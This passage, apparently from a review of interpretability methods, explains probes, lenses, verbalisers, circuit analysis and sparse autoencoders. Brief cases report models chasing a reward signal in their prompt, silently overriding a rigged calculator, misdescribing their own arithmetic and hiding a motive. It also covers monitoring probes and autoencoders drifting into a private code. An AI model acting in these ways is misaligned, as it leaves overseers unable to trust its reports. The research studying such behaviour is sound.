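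Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether pasting an activation into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with an average AUROC gap of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected more than position.

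### Information that is present but unused

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues give two reasons the model might not use it. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the information may be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer uses it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by taking the information away. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the part of the activation that lies along it can be subtracted:

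$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

With the French probe, $w$ is (2, −1) and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 5. The French average (3, 1) scores 5, so the formula subtracts (2, −1) once and leaves (1, 2), which is the English average. The probe now gives both averages the same score. A real model may hold the information in several directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe after each removal until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the edited activations and measured how well it predicted words.

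They used BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. Removing hundreds of directions might damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Removed property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
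| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. After removing this information, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags and retrained the output step. Accuracy in the 45-tag case recovered to 92.7%, so most of the lost accuracy was due to losing that property. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model depended on the property.

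These results concern only BERT's last layer, and phrase boundaries may have mattered in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance never proves that a model ignores a property, because the model may have a second copy of it elsewhere. For grammatical dependencies, the procedure removed 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has. This cut accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12.3%. Both removals damaged the model so badly that comparing them doesn't reveal much.

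### From correlation to cause

Steering gives researchers a second way to test whether a model uses a direction. The formula is

$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how far to push. With $v$ = (2, −1) and $\alpha$ = 1, the English average (1, 2) becomes (3, 1), the French average. If the model then continues an English passage in French, the direction influences the choice of language. If nothing happens, the probe had perhaps found a by-product.

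Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the model's behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the model has another copy of the information, steering can work even though removal changes nothing.

Both interventions need controls. A large enough $\alpha$ pushes activations well outside the model's normal range, and almost any vector of that size will change the output. Researchers usually compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length and check that the model still writes sensibly. A gentler alternative is to copy only the activation's component along the probe's direction from a French passage into an English one. The model itself produced that value, though it may not normally occur in combination with the rest of the activation.

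A successful intervention turns the probe's correlation into a causal finding, though it leaves open how the model worked out the language.

### Lenses

A probe needs labels, and so an idea of what to look for. Lenses avoid this by expressing an activation in the model's own vocabulary. The earliest, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes $W_U$, the matrix that turns a transformer's final activation into logits, and applies it early, at an intermediate layer:

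$$\text{logits}_\ell=W_U h_\ell.$$

The result is a guess at what the model would output if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model given "A B C A B", where "C" might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and become the top candidate by the end.

The logit lens decodes middle layers as if they stored information in the same form as the last layer, which is often false. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, but each translation is trained to match the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore tends to show the model's final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

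Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach with the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ alters the final-layer activations at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t'\ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

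Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. "Norm" rescales its input, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the lens gave the rest of "crookedly" instead.

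Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by using it to change the model's activations. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the activation's readings along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions without changing anything else, the model answered "Rugby".

A follow-up experiment helps separate the information present in a model's activations from the information the model uses. It split the full direction for a concept into the part that a few lens directions could account for and the remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. A probe might well have found the concept in the remainder, where most of the signal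 is, but the probe's direction would then have had almost no effect on what the model reported.

The Jacobian lens works with single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several tokens to spell out. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. At any layer, the lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, so the model may have relevant information stored even when the lens finds none.

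### Verbalisers

Verbalisers describe an activation in sentences. Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no training. The researcher writes a simple pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", inserts the activation at the question mark, and lets the model continue. But the model wasn't trained to process middle-layer activations in that position, so its description may be garbled.

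LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the model's activations. The training examples come from prompts with known content, such as one that asks the model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The copy receives an activation from that prompt, along with a question about how the assistant will respond, and learns to answer correctly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this method to about a million examples across several kinds of task. The training takes only 10 hours on a single H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

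Both methods need examples for which someone knows the right answer, and nobody has those for a model's unspoken reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by training two copies of the model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they report as the fraction of variance explained:

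$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

AR($z$) is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can get a high score on this measure without being true or even in English, so the two copies could invent a private code. To discourage that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned to gibberish while the score rose. To check the finished systems, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary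 meaning of the words.

They also tested the descriptions by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

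That edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector may just have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had been told to give an odd number, but its system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, though small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

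### Can a verbaliser invent things?

A linear probe returns one number from a fixed calculation, which leaves little room for invented detail. A verbaliser is a full language model that describes activations in words, and its fluent descriptions may contain claims with no basis in the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbaliser's claims about the text the model had been reading, since those are easy to verify. False claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Most were nearly right. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting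 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Question-answering verbalisers have an extra weakness, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained the model's behaviour with a story about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may have fewer of these problems. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists hallucination and vagueness as problems with current oracles.

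A verbaliser can also answer correctly by working out from the activation roughly what the text said, then answering as any reader of the text would. Such an answer adds nothing to what the researcher could have learnt by reading the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found this failure to be severe and widespread. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much one version of the autoencoder copied when it received activations from twelve tokens in a row. Its descriptions quoted on average 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text word for word, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last twelve tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, where the autoencoder reached about 0.8. So a high reconstruction score can come largely from copying. The paper doesn't regard this as a serious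 problem at present, since the twelve-token version did as well as the ordinary one on most of the other tests.

All these error rates concern the input text. The larger difficulty is that researchers want verbalisers for claims about what a model is planning or suspects, and there is no text to check those against. For now, such claims need support from another method. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this.

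### Use on production models

Anthropic used these autoencoders in its checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to search for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The team would be unlikely to have found the problem with a probe, because nobody would have thought to train one for it.

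The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring. It generates around 500 tokens of description for each activation, so covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The results also depend on the layer. In a test on a model with a deliberately hidden motive, the motive appeared in descriptions from an autoencoder just before the midpoint, but not in those from one two-thirds of the way through. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder works on lightly retrained versions of its model with little loss, so at least some of the training doesn't have to be repeated.

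Probes are far better suited to constant use because the model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only one dot product per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model to refuse such requests is not robust enough by itself, and the paper finds that probes are an effective addition that needs little compute. However, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which are common in real use.

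A probe can work well on short prompts and still fail on long ones. Suppose it scores every token, raises an alarm if any score is high enough, and wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 50,000 tokens more than 99% of the time. Averaging the scores avoids this, but then one dangerous sentence in a long document barely changes the average. A developer therefore has to test a probe on prompts as long and varied as those it will be used on, even if its AUROC on short prompts was high.

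## How does circuit analysis explain a behaviour?

An intervention can show that a model uses some piece of information, but not where the information came from or which parts of the model turn it into an answer. Researchers use circuit analysis to find that out. A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another through the residual stream.

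The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. A person could solve this by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and choosing the one left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something similar, and with which heads.

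### Activation patching

The researcher first needs a number that measures the behaviour. Here it is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Anything that makes names in general more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels out in the difference. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and it gave that name the higher probability in 99.3% of them.

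She then needs two prompts that differ only in what she wants to study. The clean prompt is the sentence above. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

Now she runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with the output that head had on the clean prompt. The later layers run as usual on the altered values. If the logit difference rises from −3 to 1.5, the head has restored

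$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)}=\frac{4.5}{6}=0.75$$

of the effect. An irrelevant head leaves the difference at −3 and scores 0. Repeating this for all 144 heads gives a ranking.

The scores don't have to add up to 1. If one head passes its result to another, restoring either may bring back most of the answer, and the scores then count the same contribution twice. The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what the method can find. Both prompts here are about giving someone a drink, so a head that detects giving has nearly the same output in each. Patching that head does almost nothing, even if the answer depends on it.

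Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. As with removal and steering, the two directions can give different results if another head does the same job.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They also refined the method to separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. Their version, which they called path patching, replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits.

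Three late heads strongly raised the logit difference by the direct route. At the final word, "to", they attended mostly to "Mary". To check whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

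Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four relevant heads in the middle layers. Patching these four heads made the name movers attend more to "John", so the four heads normally reduce this attention. They then traced the inputs of these heads in the same way and ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

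| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | Do the same job by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry this signal to the final word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
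| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

So the circuit roughly follows the three-step procedure, but the signal that reaches the name movers mostly makes them ignore the name in a particular position, and only to a smaller extent the name "John" itself. The role of the induction heads was also a surprise. They normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here they mark where a name occurred before.

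Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all the name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads had taken over. They guess that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, taught the model to work with parts missing. Whatever the cause, this makes it harder to judge a component by removing it, since the removal changes what the other components do.

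### Testing a circuit

To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Setting the outputs to zero instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output.

They proposed three criteria. Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the whole model $M$ and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit $C$.

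- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still match after the same damage. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit makes a difference, at least once some set of other heads is gone.

The second criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, A and B, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only A has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if she removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

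The circuit in GPT-2 small did well on faithfulness, recovering 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the test for minimality, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The results for completeness were mixed. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

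A circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, which suggests that faithfulness alone is a weak test. The full circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first layer is switched off.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives his present raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John in the same place had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

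### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the patching into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from a graph of the whole model and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a threshold, it deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

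*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, without human intervention. Conmy and colleagues claim only that it recovers most of a known circuit and automates part of the work. A person still has to choose the behaviour, metric and prompts first, and then work out what the surviving components do.

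Testing every component separately is slow. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLPs, and more than 200,000 individual neurons. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient:

$$\Delta m\approx(a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Suppose a component's activation is 0.2 on the clean prompt and 0.7 on the corrupted one, and the metric falls by 4 for each unit the activation rises. The estimated effect of patching is 0.5 × (−4) = −2. A computer can calculate the gradients for all components together and score them all at once. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes between 0.2 and 0.7, so a common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

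### Do circuits hold on other prompts?

A circuit that explains only the sentences used to find it is of little use. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

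Circuits for simple sequence completion (the "ABABA" kind of task) transferred every time, but for indirect objects only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. Performance sometimes dropped sharply. In one task, a model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a particular box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

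A circuit that transfers in only one direction can still be correct, because the model may use the same mechanism for the easy and hard versions of a task and add something for the hard one. But the result is a reason not to speak of *the* circuit for a task.

Rai and colleagues also showed how this can go unnoticed. They ran a standard discovery method on a mixture of addition problems and the box questions. The circuit found for each task alone was nearly useless on the other task, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is the score with all the circuit's components switched off. Yet the method returned one circuit for the mixture, with faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms, but the faithfulness scores didn't reveal this. To avoid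 the problem, they first group prompts by which edges matter for each, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since similar edge scores don't prove a shared mechanism.

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, then switched off each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of these circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which the models seem to need for every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but a typical prompt shared only about 4% of its important neurons with the set that recurred in at least half the prompts for the same task.

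Their most worrying result comes from comparing discovery methods. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG applied to two different tasks gave 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. These were automatic searches without the head-by-head checks that Wang and colleagues carried out, and such checks now look necessary.

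### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs may be too large to serve as the parts of an explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a replacement model. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

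That is too inaccurate to study directly, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model had. The copy now gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product,

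$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. If a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 3. Adding up all such contributions gives the target's total input.

The graph of these contributions can have millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes that influence the output least, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and manually group similar ones into supernodes.

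The resulting picture describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, tested several such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin without representing the state.

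The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

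They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to output the capital of California.

The graphs also showed a mismatch between what the model did and how it described it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the sum at about 92 and another to work out that the last digit was 5, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

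### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

The biggest gap is in explaining attention. The method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the head attended there. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the interesting part, which is how the model found the word that followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the option marked B but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.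 Later work has made some progress on explaining attention patterns, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that it doesn't usually yield simple circuits.

Error nodes can also hide the entire mechanism behind a behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. Safety researchers would most want explanations for unusual inputs like this one.

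A graph of active features also omits inactive ones, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why the declining features were inactive.

Finally, the replacement model may produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is far easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small changes in the replacement and the original, and found that the effects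 were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

### Automating the graphs

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for open-weight models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since published replications and extensions. Grouping the features is the slow part. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

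Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to group them. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97. They then had it annotate 1,000 graphs of completions to Wikipedia text, and a second model selected the graphs worth human review. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing the features to describing the groups and checking the descriptions.

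The figure of 97 out of 100 probably overstates how well the method works, because finding a step that everyone expects is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of. Results on the famous examples may be inflated too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic (Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley). GPT-5 was evidently drawing on published accounts, so an automated researcher that reports this circuit may be remembering it rather than discovering it.

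### Training models with small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the method of analysis. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost everything. The team trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They started with a dense model and, after each training step, kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left.

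They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node held at its average value. Each node is a single neuron or a single value that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, so these nodes are much finer than attention heads. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

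The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a person can follow all of it. At the opening mark, the first MLP writes two numbers. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first number as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second number as its value, so it carries the type of mark to the place where the model must close the string.

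Gao and colleagues got a more surprising prediction from the circuit for nested lists in code. The model has to close an inner list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. It measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough list would bring the average below the model's threshold and make it close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

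Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best dense models, and had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They interpreted three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the more complicated circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

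A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

To apply this to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call these results preliminary. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take far too much compute.

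## What do feature dictionaries find?

Gao and colleagues got small, readable circuits by training their own models. Researchers who study a finished model have to work with its existing activations, and its neurons are hard to interpret. A single neuron might respond to unrelated inputs, such as legal citations and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A feature dictionary is an attempt to find units that are easier to interpret. It is a long list of directions learned from the model's activations, each of which should ideally stand for one thing.

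### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Such a model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, and too few dimensions to keep all the feature directions perpendicular.

Suppose activations have two entries and the model needs three features. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

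$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three feature directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes these to 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of the three features. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features if only one appears at a time.

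If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features are still detectable, but at half their true strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). So superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Sparsity is plausible for language, since a sentence about baseball rarely also concerns Byzantine art. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much milder than in this example.

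The example also produces polysemantic neurons, since both entries of the activation respond to more than one feature. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, and the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Dictionaries can also yield readable features without superposition, so their success doesn't prove the hypothesis.

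### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers may be able to work out the list from many activations. Neuroscientists studied a similar problem in the 1990s. They broke natural images into sparse building blocks and found that the blocks resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

The standard tool today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

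$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d.$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each row of $W_e$ works like a linear probe trained without labels. The second formula is the decoder, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions in the dictionary. The constant $b_d$ sets the point from which the SAE measures activations, and $b_e$ sets how strong a reading must be for a feature to count as active. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries with about 16,000 features and with about a million.

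Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

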